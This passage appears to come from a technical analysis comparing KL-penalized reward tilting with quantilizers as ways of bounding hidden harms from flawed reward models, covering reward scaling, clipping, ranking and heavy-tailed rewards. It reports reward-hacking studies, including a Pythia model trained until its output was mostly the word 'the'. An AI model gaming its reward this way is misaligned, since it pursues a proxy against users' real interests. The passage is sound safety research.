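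But at equal M, the tilt gets less expected reward than the quantilizer. In the example, matching the quantilizer's expected reward requires β = 2.77, which makes the top output 6.1 times as likely instead of 3.94. At that β, the quantilizer does better if the harm is in the very highest-scoring outputs, as is likely with a flawed reward, while the tilt does better if the harm is in the second tier, where the tilt's ratio is about 1.

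### Choosing β for a target factor

To limit M to 100, set the equivalent q to 0.01 and solve

E_p[exp(−β(r_max − r))] = 0.01

The left side is 1 at β = 0 and falls steadily toward a as β grows. If a is below the target q, there is one solution, which a computer can find by bisection. If a is at least q, every β satisfies the limit, and the developer can simply maximize the reward, as long as probability is divided among the best outputs in proportion to the base distribution.

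The pass/fail formula has an explicit solution when a is below q:

β = (1/R) · log((1 − a) / (q − a))

For q = 0.01 and R = 1, β can be up to 4.7 at a pass rate of 0.001 and up to 6.9 at a pass rate of 0.009. At a pass rate of 0.01, β has no upper limit.

Without the full distribution, the ceilings can still be used to choose a safe β, but it will be smaller than the one from the exact equation. Setting β to log(1/q)/R is always safe. If the mean reward is known, log(1/q)/(r_max − E_p[r]) is also safe. In the three-output example with a target factor of 10, using the range gives β = 2.86 and an actual factor of 6.4, while using the mean gives β = 3.14 and a factor of 7.4. The exact equation gives β = 3.85.

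A language model has a different base distribution for each prompt, so the exact solution also differs from prompt to prompt. Developers who train with a single β therefore get a different M on each prompt. With βR = 5 and a pass/fail reward, M is about 2 on a prompt that the model passes half the time and about 148 on one that it almost never passes. A pass on the harder prompt is also weaker evidence of a good output, because any steady rate of false passes makes up a larger share of all passes when true passes are rare. With the range ceiling, developers don't need to find the hardest prompt, because keeping βR at or below 4.6 limits M to 100 on every prompt.

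### Estimating the maximum and the normalizer

A developer can't sum over every possible response, so they estimate the equivalent q by sampling from the base distribution and averaging exp(−β(r_max − r)). This works reasonably well if the scoring method fixes r_max. Each sampled value lies between 0 and 1, so with n samples the estimate's relative standard error is at most 1/√(nq). For q = 0.01, 10,000 samples give a relative standard error of about 10% or less.

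Using the highest reward in the sample as r_max is dangerous because it can make the estimate of M too low, and nothing in the sample reveals the error. Suppose that passing earns 1, failing earns 0, the pass rate is one in a million, and β = 5. A sample of 10,000 outputs has a 99% chance of containing no pass. All the sampled rewards are then 0, so the estimate of M is 1, when the true value is 148. With the correct maximum, the same sample gives an estimate of 148.4, which is almost exactly right. Missing the rare passes still makes the estimate of Z too low, but this error is in the safe direction because it raises the estimate of M.

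If the assumed maximum reward is above the true maximum, the bound still holds but is looser than necessary. For example, if a judge scores responses out of 10 but no response can score above 8, using 10 with β = 1 overstates M by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4.

A developer can also create a known maximum by capping the reward. If 5% of base outputs reach the cap, M is at most 20 for every β, as it was for the quantilizer with a capped reward. The tilt then multiplies the probability of every output above the cap by the same factor. *ExpBoN* caps part of the score in a system where a small model drafts reasoning steps for a large one. That part is the log ratio of the two models' probabilities, which may otherwise have no useful upper limit. Liu and colleagues prove that drawing more candidates cannot remove the distortion the cap introduces.

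Some knowledge of M is necessary even to sample from the tilt by rejection. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that estimates Z from a batch of base samples and then accepts or rejects fresh ones, but the user must supply a limit on the density ratio. With a limit of 100 and a failure probability of 1%, each of the two stages uses up to about 2,400 samples. If the algorithm accepts none of the fresh samples, it returns an ordinary base output.

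They also prove that a large factor can make the tilt hard to learn by any method. Their construction hides one high-reward response among many. An algorithm needs on the order of M base samples to find it, unless the algorithm queries the reward for a large share of all responses or searches a high-dimensional space of possible models. For very large M, the lower bound on the number of samples stops growing with M and depends only on β. This gives some practical protection, since training may never find an output that the exact tilt would make a thousand times as likely. But it is a poor basis for a safety guarantee, because a later training run with more samples could find that output.

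### When an agent's actions have random results

The ceiling exp(βR) applies to a language model's response because the model generates every token, and the prompt and those tokens determine the whole text. When an agent acts in the world, the outcome also depends on events the agent does not choose. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, points out that the usual argument for the ceiling fails in this case.

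Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for obtaining a file and 0 otherwise, and that β = 5. Ordinary actions never succeed. An unusual action, which the base agent takes one time in a million, succeeds 99% of the time. If it fails, a second, equally rare action always succeeds.

After a failure, the optimal policy under the KL penalty makes the second action about exp(5), or 148, times as likely as it is under the base agent. Before any failure, the first action has an expected reward of about 0.99, so the policy makes it about exp(4.95), or 141, times as likely. A history in which the agent tries the first action, fails, and then takes the second is therefore about 21,000 times as likely as under the base agent, although the total reward never exceeds 1.

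This could not happen in a predictable environment, because the agent would know in advance that the first action would fail, and the policy would not raise its probability. Here the same unit of reward raises the probability of two unusual actions, because it is still available after the first one fails. The history is still very rare, but a harm confined to such histories can grow by far more than a factor of exp(βR).

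Liu proves a weaker relation for agents of this kind. If an event has probability p under the optimal policy, its base probability is at least a constant times p raised to some exponent. The exponent is greater than 1 and grows with β and task length. The possible amplification is therefore larger for rarer events, and no single factor bounds it for all events.

### The exponential mechanism in differential privacy

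Differential privacy, which limits how much an algorithm's output can reveal about any one person in a dataset, has used the same formula since 2007. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of every possible output by a factor of at most exp(ε). The exponential mechanism achieves this by choosing an output with probability proportional to the exponential of a score computed from the data. The strength of the privacy guarantee depends on how much one person's data can change the scores.

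Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF*, observe that the tilted distribution generalizes this mechanism by adding the base distribution as a factor. They prove that if one person's data can change any output's reward by at most Δ, sampling from the tilt is 2βΔ-differentially private. One βΔ comes from the change in the output's reward and the other from the change in Z.

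The cost bound involves a similar comparison between a different pair of distributions. The base distribution is the tilt with a reward of zero everywhere, so M measures the effect of replacing zero with r. Applying the privacy bound directly, with rewards from 0 to R, would give a factor of exp(2βR). At βR = 5, this is about 22,000, while the true ceiling is about 148.

Dong, Durfee and Rogers (2019), in *Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity*, avoid the extra factor of two in the exponent by using the range of the score changes (the largest minus the smallest) instead of the largest change in any one score. The log probability ratios then lie in an interval of width ε that contains zero. For the tilt and its base distribution, the interval has width βR and its upper end is log M.

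In the pass/fail example with βR = 5, the window runs from −2.76 to 2.24 when the pass rate is 0.1, and from just below 0 to almost 5 when it is one in a million. The width is 5 in both cases. Tilting makes failing outputs much rarer when passes are common, and makes passing outputs much more common when passes are rare. Privacy depends on both ends of the window, whereas the hidden-cost bound depends only on the upper end.

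The two guarantees can also differ greatly in strength for the same model. One person's influence on a learned reward usually shrinks as the dataset grows, and Zhang and colleagues show that ε can fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of data points. The reward range does not shrink as data is added. A model trained on a million people's judgments could therefore reveal almost nothing about any of them and still make a harmful output exp(βR) times as likely.

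## How the scale of the reward changes the bound

The effect of a given β depends on the units of the reward. Suppose one judge scores responses from 0 to 1 and another gives ten times those scores. The two judges rank every response identically, so quantilizing gives the same distribution for both, but tilting at the same β gives a different distribution for each.

### Shifting and stretching the reward

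Adding a constant k to every reward multiplies both the weights exp(βr) and the normalizer Z by exp(βk), so every density ratio stays the same. The log of an output's density ratio is βr(y) − log Z, so two rewards can give the same tilt at the same β only if they differ by a constant.

Multiplying the reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten, because only the product βr enters the formula. The ceiling rises from exp(βR) to exp(10βR), the tenth power of the original. Suppose code earns 1 for passing its tests and 0 for failing, almost no base outputs pass, and β = 0.5. Tilting then makes a passing output about 1.65 times as likely. Raising the reward for passing to 10 without changing β increases that factor to about 148.

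A quantilizer uses only the order of the rewards, including ties. Any strictly increasing change to the reward, such as multiplying it by ten or taking the logarithm of positive rewards, preserves that order and so leaves the q-quantilizer's output distribution unchanged. The knapsack argument also applies to the changed reward, so the same distribution has the highest expected reward under every such change, among distributions that satisfy the cap on density ratios.

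### Where a learned reward gets its scale

Most reward models for chatbots learn from pairs of responses in which a person has picked the better one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a judge prefers the first response:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))))

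A reward difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% preference, 4.6 to 99%, and 6.9 to 99.9%. The scale therefore measures how reliably people agree, not how much the difference matters. For example, nearly everyone may prefer a response without a typo to the same response with one, even if the typo matters little. If every label for some kind of pair agrees, a wider gap always fits the data slightly better, so the size of the gap also depends on when training stops.

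Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only needs to rank outputs correctly. A correct ranking is enough for a quantilizer, but not for tilting with a fixed β.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that the comparisons also leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt. For example, adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt changes none of the predicted preferences. The constant does not affect the tilted distribution, because each prompt has its own normalizer, and in their experiments, centering the rewards for each prompt had no effect by itself. The constant becomes a problem only when a developer applies a nonlinear change to the reward, such as a cap.

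Differences between prompts in the spread of rewards affect the tilt. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) asked a model to complete a polite refusal beginning "Thank you for your", then a word such as "bid", then "but". The reward scale changed with the word. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts and found that the shape of the reward distribution also varied between prompts.

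If a prompt's base rewards spread evenly over an interval of width w, the general formula for M becomes

M = βw / (1 − exp(−βw))

At β = 5, the factor is 1.58 for a prompt with width 0.2, 5.03 at width 1, and 20 at width 4. The equivalent q falls from 0.63 to 0.05, even though β stays the same.

### One output in a million with a reward of 20

Evenly spread rewards are an easy case for tilting because many outputs score close to the maximum. Suppose instead that a few outputs, with a total base probability of one in a million, have a reward of 20, and the rewards of the rest are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

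At β = 1, the ordinary outputs contribute e − 1, or about 1.72, to the normalizer, and the outliers contribute exp(20)/1,000,000, or about 485. The outliers therefore receive about 99.6% of the tilted probability. M is about 996,000, compared with about 1.58 without them.

A reward twenty times the usual maximum is more likely to come from a flaw in the reward model than from an exceptionally good response. If the outliers are harmful, tilting raises the probability of harm from one in a million to nearly one. The 0.01-quantilizer produces them at most one time in 10,000, whether their reward is 20 or 1.01. The tilted distribution is very sensitive to the size of the reward. The outliers would receive about 1.3% of the probability if their reward were 10, and about half if it were 14.4.

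### Clipping the reward

The most direct remedy is to cap the reward. In the outlier example, a cap of 1 brings M back to 1.58, and a cap of 5 gives about 86. To keep M at or below 100, the developer can set the cap as high as 5.1.

But the cap is in the reward's own units, and because of the undetermined constant, the same cap can cut off a different fraction of responses on each prompt. A cap of 5 may affect only the top 1% of responses on one prompt. On another, every response may score above 5, so capping gives them all the same reward and tilting leaves the distribution unchanged.

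Wang and colleagues use a softer cap with a separate position for each prompt. They replace the reward r with

u = log σ(r − r_ref), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

r_ref is the reward of a response that is already good enough. Well below r_ref, u rises at about the same rate as r. Above it, u levels off toward zero. The paper gives the example of two responses that people would prefer to the reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time. At β = 1, tilting by the raw reward favors the second response by an additional factor of about 10, while tilting by u favors it by a factor of only 1.01. At β = 10, the two factors would be about ten billion and 1.1.

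For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set r_ref at the 85th percentile of base rewards. They estimated it with models that predict the mean and standard deviation of each prompt's rewards, trained on 64 sampled responses per prompt. This choice also implies a limit on M. The weight exp(βu) equals σ(r − r_ref) raised to the power β, so it never exceeds 1, and it is at least 2^(−β) for the 15% of base outputs at or above the reference. Therefore

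M ≤ 2^β / 0.15

At β = 1, the limit is 13.3 on every prompt if the percentile is accurate. In the outlier example, the actual factor is 2.4. At β = 10, the limit is about 6,800, so this transformation still needs a moderate β.

In experiments with a small PaLM 2 model, training on u gave higher win rates than training on the raw reward at every KL divergence from the base model. Models trained on u also used two known shortcuts less: formatting answers as lists and advising people to consult a professional. With the same r_ref for every prompt, training on u did worse than training on the raw reward, as expected given the undetermined constant.

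Every form of clipping discards differences above the cap, and sometimes those differences are central to the task. Kwa and colleagues warn that bounding a reward can misstate the goal. They give the example of a stock-trading agent, which has no incentive to account for rare, enormous gains and losses if its profits are clipped. In Atari games, by contrast, researchers routinely clip each change in score to between −1 and 1 without bad effects.

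The designer can avoid part of the trading problem by leaving losses unclipped, since a finite M requires only an upper limit. It also helps to cap a trade's expected profit instead of clipping each outcome to an interval before averaging, because the average then counts possible disasters in full.

### Standardizing the rewards on each prompt

*Learnable Chernoff Baselines* handles differences between prompts by subtracting each prompt's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean does not change the tilt. Dividing by the standard deviation has the same effect as using a larger β on prompts where the rewards are close together. If the reward distributions differ only in location and width, standardizing removes the differences entirely. For example, M at β = 1 is 3.58 for evenly spread rewards of any width.

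Standardizing the reward does not protect against outliers. In the outlier example, the outliers are so rare that the standard deviation is 0.289 with or without them. Dividing by it moves them from 19.5 above the mean to 67 above, and their share of the tilted probability rises from 99.6% to almost exactly 100%.

With pass/fail rewards, standardizing produces the strongest tilt on prompts where passes are rarest and least trustworthy. If a share a of base outputs pass, the standardized gap between passing and failing is 1/√(a(1 − a)). This gap is 2 when half of the outputs pass, about 10 when 1% do, and 1,000 when one in a million does. At β = 1, the corresponding values of M are 1.76, 99.6 and almost a million, whereas M could not exceed 2.72 with the original rewards of 0 and 1.

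Standardizing the scores also amplifies noise. If all the responses to a prompt are equally good and the judge's scores differ only by chance, those chance differences get as much influence as real differences have on other prompts.

### Replacing rewards with ranks

Ranking removes both scale and shape. Each output's new reward is the share of base outputs that score no higher, so an output at the 90th percentile gets 0.9 on every prompt. When there are no ties, the ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1, and for every prompt

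M = β / (1 − exp(−β))

In the outlier example, the outliers now rank only slightly above the best ordinary outputs, and M at β = 1 is 1.58.

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use ranks because the normalizer Z is then known in advance to be (exp(β) − 1)/β. They calculate that if raw rewards followed a standard normal distribution, estimating Z at β = 10 would take about 10^40 samples. Their method trains a model to match a target log density ratio for each response, and no target exceeds log M. Their experiments use KL weights of 0.1 and 0.003, which correspond to β = 10 and β = 333, and M is almost equal to β in both cases. Most of their best models used the weaker penalty, 0.003, so good performance may require an M in the hundreds.

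Discarding the scale did not make the reward less useful in those experiments. On LeetCode programming problems, the trained model passed 32.7% of test cases on average, compared with 30.2% for direct preference optimization and 20.9% for the starting model. But the trained networks only approximate their targets, and Matrenok and colleagues did not measure the largest density ratio.

How ties are counted can change M greatly. Matrenok and colleagues count ties in full, which can only raise ranks and leaves the highest rank at 1, so the formula above remains an upper limit. Balashankar and colleagues count half of the ties. With a pass/fail reward, passing outputs then rank exactly 0.5 above failing ones at every pass rate, and M can approach exp(β/2). If 1% of outputs pass and β = 10, half-counting gives M = 60 and raises the pass rate to 60%, while full counting gives M = 1.1 and barely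 raises the pass rate.

Estimating ranks accurately also requires enough samples. With 100 base samples, a standard inequality guarantees that, with 95% probability, every estimated rank is within 0.14 of the true one. At β = 10, an error of that size changes an output's weight by a factor of about 4. With a single sample, the estimated rank is 1 for outputs that match or beat it and 0 for all others. On about one prompt in a hundred, that sample will be in the top 1%, and an exact tilt at β = 10 would then have a factor of about 100 or more instead of 10.

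Finally, ranks discard the size of the differences in reward. This doesn't affect a quantilizer within one prompt, but a developer may want to accept a larger M on prompts where a better answer is worth much more, and can't identify those prompts from ranks.

### Tilt and quantilizer on the same ranks

We can compare the two rules exactly when the ranks are evenly spread. The table shows a 0.1-quantilizer, the tilt with the same worst-case factor, and the tilt with the same KL divergence (log 10, or 2.30).

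| Rule | M | KL divergence | Mean rank | Probability given to the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1-quantilizer | 10 | 2.30 | 0.950 | 10% |
| Tilt, β = 10 | 10 | 1.30 | 0.900 | 9.5% |
| Tilt, β = 27.2 | 27.2 | 2.30 | 0.963 | 24% |

At equal M, the quantilizer has a higher expected reward than the tilt because it maximizes expected reward for a given largest ratio. The tilt's ratio reaches 10 only at the highest reward and is 3.7 at the 90th percentile, so 37% of its outputs come from below that percentile.

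At equal KL divergence, the tilt has a higher expected reward than the quantilizer because it maximizes expected reward for a given average log ratio. The logarithm grows slowly, so a few large ratios add little to the average. The tilt can therefore put much more probability on the highest ranks, where its ratio reaches 27.

The same pattern holds for any β above about 5. At equal M, the tilt's mean rank falls short of 1 by twice as much as the quantilizer's. At equal KL divergence, the tilt's worst-case factor is larger by a factor of e, or about 2.7. When the reward is a rank, tilting is therefore worse than quantilizing by only a modest constant factor, whereas with raw rewards the gap can grow exponentially.

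### InfAlign

Balashankar and colleagues use ranks, which they call calibrated rewards, to train models for use with a further selection step. For example, a developer may plan to draw several responses and return the best, or may expect an attacker to draw several and use the worst. Their method ranks the rewards, applies an increasing function Φ suited to that step, and then trains with the usual KL penalty. They prove that without ties, the KL divergence depends only on Φ and β, and not on the base or reward model. The same is true of M:

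M = exp(βΦ(1)) / ∫₀¹ exp(βΦ(u)) du

The choice of Φ can undo the benefit of ranking. The recommended Φ for picking the best of four responses is Φ(u) = exp(10u), which runs from 1 to about 22,000. At β = 1, the exact tilt then has a factor of about 220,000. The recommended Φ for defending against attackers is Φ(u) = −exp(−10u), which separates bad outputs from mediocre ones and is nearly flat at the top. Even at β = 10, its factor is only 1.4. Avoiding the worst outputs requires a much smaller M than pursuing the best, because it only slightly increases the probability of everything else.

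The experiments used PaLM 2 models, with 100 base samples per prompt for the ranking, which took about 29% of total training time. A larger PaLM 2 model judged the results. Compared with the best earlier method, win rates improved by up to 3% for helpfulness and 8% for summarization when each model returned the best of four responses. Win rates for harmlessness improved by up to 5% when each model returned the worst of four. These win rates measure usefulness and provide little evidence about rare harms.

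Balashankar and colleagues also report that calibration reduces reward hacking. They added a phrase such as "Sure" to the preferred responses in the training data, then tested the reward models on pairs where the phrase appeared in the worse response. The calibrated models stayed more accurate. Ranking alone cannot explain this, because exact ranking never reverses the order of two responses to the same prompt. The difference must come from how they trained or estimated the calibrated models.

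### Calibrating the strength of the tilt

Instead of changing the reward, a developer can tune its weight against correct answers. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, do this for a more general family of distributions:

s(y) ∝ p(y)^α · exp(βr(y))

The name stands for "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool", since the method can combine several models and rewards, each with its own weight. At α = 1, the method is the ordinary tilt. A larger α "tempers" the base distribution by favoring its most likely outputs, and α = 0 removes the base distribution's influence.

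The weights are chosen by gradient ascent on the average true reward over a small calibration set. If someone multiplies the reward by ten, calibration can compensate with a weight one tenth as large. But the same weights apply to every prompt, so differences between prompts in the spread of the reward remain.

One experiment used ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with images, and an artificial reward that favored the wrong answer at a chosen rate. The researchers calibrated on 200 questions and tested on 4,041. The base model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, was right 63.4% of the time. With α fixed at 1 and β kept at or above zero, calibration set β to zero once the reward's accuracy fell to about 40%, which is roughly chance. At that setting, the output distribution is the same as the base distribution and M is 1.

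When both weights were free and the reward was accurate, the best α was close to zero. This is good for accuracy, but the cost bound no longer holds. Suppose a question has five options and the base model picks one of them one time in a million. With α = 0 and equal rewards, that option's probability rises to 0.2, an increase by a factor of 200,000.

A second experiment, also with 200 calibration questions, pooled four small language models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. When Qwen2-1.5B wrote the candidate answers, accuracy rose from 44.1% to 64.2%, compared with 63.2% for the strongest best-of-N baseline. With Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four models, accuracy rose only from 81.5% to 83.9%, slightly below best-of-N.

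This kind of calibration can detect a reward that is often wrong, but not one that fails rarely and badly. The math experiment used at most 40,000 responses for calibration, with up to 200 candidates for each of 200 questions. An error with a probability of one in a million would have about a 4% chance of appearing among them at least once. If the reward looks reliable on every calibration question, a larger weight always looks better, so Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino include an optional penalty on large weights, but this penalty does not set a limit on M.

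## Tilting by a reward with no maximum

The formula for the tilt's worst-case factor, exp(βr_max)/Z, requires a maximum reward. Most reward models have none, as Mroueh points out in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024), because they end in a linear layer whose single output has no built-in upper limit. How much of the guarantee remains then depends on how quickly high rewards become rare under the base distribution.

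### Normally distributed rewards

Suppose that the base rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Multiplying its bell curve by exp(βr) gives another bell curve, because completing the square in the exponent gives

−(r − μ)²/(2σ²) + βr = −(r − μ − βσ²)²/(2σ²) + βμ + β²σ²/2

The tilted rewards are therefore normal with the same standard deviation and a mean of μ + βσ². The last two terms do not depend on r, and together they equal log Z. If z is the number of standard deviations by which an output's reward exceeds the base mean, its density ratio is

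w = exp(βσz − β²σ²/2)

Under the tilted distribution z averages βσ, so the average log ratio, which is the KL divergence, is β²σ²/2.

At βσ = 2, the tilt raises the mean reward by two standard deviations and the KL divergence is 2. The density ratio is 1 at z = 1, about 55 at z = 3, about 3,000 at z = 5 and about 66 million at z = 10. For every positive β, the ratio has no upper limit, so M is infinite.

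If the reward has no maximum, no finite multiple of the expected base cost can bound the expected hidden cost after tilting. For any reward level t, a cost function can assign k/P(r > t) to every output with reward above t and zero to all others. Its expected cost under the base distribution is k for every t. Tilting multiplies this expected cost by the ratio of the tilted to the base probability of exceeding t. That ratio is at least w(t), because every output above t has a density ratio of at least w(t), and w(t) grows without bound as t increases.

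The costs in this construction also grow without limit. If the cost is instead 1 when a harm happens and 0 when it doesn't, a weaker kind of bound still holds. The worst case for a harm with base probability p is that it occurs on exactly the outputs in the top fraction p of rewards, by the same knapsack argument as for the quantilizer. The table compares how much the tilt with βσ = 2 and the quantilizer with the same KL divergence, which has q = exp(−2), or about 0.135, can raise the probability of such a harm.

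| Base probability | Highest probability after tilting | Tilt's factor | Quantilizer's factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 37 | 7.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.3% | 430 | 7.4 |
| 1 in a million | 0.3% | 3,000 | 7.4 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.003% | 32,000 | 7.4 |

The factor is larger for rarer harms, although the resulting probability is still lower. For the one-in-a-million harm, the factor is 87 at βσ = 1 and about 40,000 at βσ = 3.

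As with ranked rewards, the tilt has a higher mean reward than the quantilizer at equal KL divergence. The tilt's mean is 2 standard deviations above the base mean, while the quantilizer's is 1.61 above. Mroueh proves that when the reward's tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, no selection rule can raise the mean reward by more than σ√(2·KL), and the normal tilt reaches this limit. A quantilizer needs q = 0.058 to match the tilt's mean reward, which gives it a worst-case factor of 17.

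### Exponential tails and a critical β

A normal tail shrinks fast enough to outpace exp(βr) at any β. An exponential tail does not. Suppose that base rewards are exponentially distributed with mean μ, so that P(r > t) = exp(−t/μ). Each extra unit of reward multiplies the weight by exp(β) and the base density by exp(−1/μ). When β is below 1/μ the product shrinks, and

Z = 1/(1 − βμ)

When β is 1/μ or more, the product never shrinks, Z is infinite, and dividing by it no longer gives a probability distribution.

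Below the critical value, the tilted rewards are again exponential, with mean μ/(1 − βμ). For μ = 1, the mean is 2 at β = 0.5, 10 at β = 0.9 and 100 at β = 0.99. If the harmful outputs are the top fraction p by reward, tilting raises their probability from p to p^(1−βμ). At β = 0.5 this is the square root of p, so a one-in-a-million harm becomes one in a thousand, although the KL divergence is only 0.31. With the same KL divergence, a tilt on normal rewards would multiply the probability of this harm by at most 36, and a quantilizer would multiply it by at most 1.4.

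At the critical value, the objective that the tilt is meant to maximize has no maximum. When μ = 1 and the objective has β = 1, the expected reward minus the KL divergence for a tilt of strength b < 1 is 1 − log(1 − b), which increases without limit as b approaches 1. Mroueh analyzes a broader family of rewards, called sub-gamma, for which the bound on Z also applies only below a critical β.

Multiplying all rewards by ten divides the critical β by ten, so changing the units of reward while keeping β fixed can make the tilted distribution undefined.

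### Heavy tails and rewards that cost almost no KL

For a heavy-tailed reward, the critical value of β is zero. Suppose that P(r > t) = 1/t³ for every t above 1, which gives a mean reward of 1.5. The density is 3/r⁴, and its product with exp(0.01r) falls until r = 400 and then rises without bound. Z is therefore infinite at β = 0.01, and it is also infinite at every smaller positive β.

Sampling would not reveal the problem. Only one base output in 64 million scores above 400, so a million samples would typically give an estimate of Z near 1.015, which would wrongly suggest that tilting barely changes the distribution.

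With no tilted distribution, what does the KL penalty favor? The first theorem of Kwa and colleagues shows that under a heavy-tailed reward, some distributions have as high a mean reward as we like and a KL divergence as close to zero as we like. Their construction picks a high reward level t and scales up the outputs above it until their total probability is g/t, for a fixed number g. It scales down everything else to compensate. The outputs above t score more than t, so they contribute more than g to the mean reward. The KL divergence is roughly

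(g/t) · log((g/t) / P(r > t))

Under a heavy tail, log(1/P(r > t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the whole expression goes to zero. These are the results for the cubic tail with g = 10:

| t | Base probability above t | New probability above t | Mean reward | KL divergence | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻² | 16.5 | 0.15 | 10⁷ |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁵ | 16.5 | 0.0003 | 10¹³ |
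| 10⁹ | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻⁸ | 16.5 | 0.0000004 | 10¹⁹ |

With each row of the table, the KL divergence from the base distribution shrinks while the worst-case factor grows a millionfold. If the new probability shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/t, the mean reward also grows without limit. Kwa and colleagues use a probability of 1/t^0.8 as an example.

The same construction fails for light tails. With an exponential tail, log(1/P(r > t)) is t/μ, so the KL divergence settles near g/μ instead of going to zero. With a normal tail, the divergence grows. Their second theorem states that, in general, under a light-tailed reward, a limit on KL divergence also limits the mean reward, and the gain over the base distribution goes to zero as the KL divergence does.

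A language model produces text token by token, so it cannot choose a distribution over rewards directly. The third theorem of Kwa and colleagues covers this case. The tokens determine the whole text and its reward, so a model can reproduce any reweighting of complete responses through its next-token probabilities. If the true value of responses is light-tailed and errors make the reward heavy-tailed, the model's expected reward can then grow without limit while its KL divergence goes to zero and its expected true value becomes no higher than the base model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target.

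The theorems prove that such models exist but don't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that under a fixed KL penalty, reward and KL divergence would more likely both keep growing, in which case true value might still rise. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the KL divergence at a target. A model can then raise its reward by making rare exploits more extreme, and it can free up some KL divergence for this by letting the quality of its ordinary responses fall toward the base level.

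They also deliberately produced the failure in Pythia 1B, a small language model. They trained it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and adjusted the penalty to hold the KL divergence near 0.5. The proxy reward was the sum of a reward model's score, which stood in for true value, and a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later, its responses consisted largely of that word and the proxy reward exceeded a billion, a failure that clipping the reward would have prevented.

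The order in which a reward ranks outputs does not determine whether the reward is heavy-tailed. The cube of a normally distributed reward ranks outputs the same way but is heavy-tailed, so its tilt does not exist at any positive β. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied a similar order-preserving change. They raised a small reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, kept the original signs, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the result with a KL penalty. As the trained model moved away from its starting point, the transformed reward generally kept rising, while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. The heavier tail may not be the only cause, because the eighth power also turns a score of 2 into 256, which greatly strengthens the optimization at a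 fixed penalty.

### Independent errors and true value

Kwa and colleagues also prove a theorem about rewards of the form r = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no maximum, then the average true value under the tilt grows without limit as β grows.

The reason is that the weight factorizes:

exp(β(X + V)) = exp(βX) · exp(βV)

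Because X and V are independent, their joint base probability is also a product, so the tilted distribution is the product of a tilted distribution for X and a tilted distribution for V. The true value V therefore has the same distribution after tilting as it would if the developer had tilted by V alone with the same β.

The error still adds to the KL divergence. Suppose that the true value V is normal with a standard deviation of 2 and the error X is normal with a standard deviation of 1. At β = 1, tilting raises the average of V by 4 and the average of X by 1. The KL divergence is 2.5, of which 0.5 comes from the increase in X.

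The factorization requires Z to stay finite as β grows, which light tails in the sense used here do not ensure. Suppose the true value V is normal with standard deviation 1 and the error X is exponential with mean 1. The tilt then exists only for β below 1, so it always raises the average true value by less than 1, while the average error grows without limit as β approaches 1. The theorem therefore requires tails that shrink faster than every exponential, as normal tails do.

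A rise in average true value does not bound hidden cost. In the all-normal example the average rises, but M is infinite, so a harm concentrated in the outputs with the largest errors can grow by any factor.

Independence is the harder assumption to accept, and Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate it. In one of their counterexamples, V is standard normal, and the reward is exact except when V lies between −1 and 1, where the error is normal with variance 4. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value, but the highest rewards come from mediocre outputs with large positive errors. At β = 3, a perfect reward would raise the average true value to 3, whereas this one raises it only to about 0.63. The average never exceeds 1, however large β is.

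Dependence does not always do this much damage. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study a true value V and an error X that are jointly normal and possibly correlated. They prove that selecting for ever higher rewards still raises the true value without limit if V has a larger variance than X. Tilting changes the average true value by β times its covariance with the reward, Var(V) + Cov(V, X), which is always positive under the same condition. If V has variance 1, X has variance 4 and their correlation is −0.75, the covariance is −0.5, so the average true value falls steadily as β increases. The reward is then negatively correlated with true value before any optimization, which a modest set of expert labels could reveal.

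A reward can also be helpful at first and harmful later, even when all its tails are normal. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider questions whose answers are either right or wrong, with normally distributed rewards in each group. When a developer picks the highest-scoring of many answers, the group with the larger standard deviation eventually wins, even if its average reward is lower. The tilt behaves in the same way. If correct answers score d higher on average and have standard deviation σ_c, and wrong ones have σ_w, tilting multiplies the odds of a correct answer by

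exp(βd − β²(σ_w² − σ_c²)/2)

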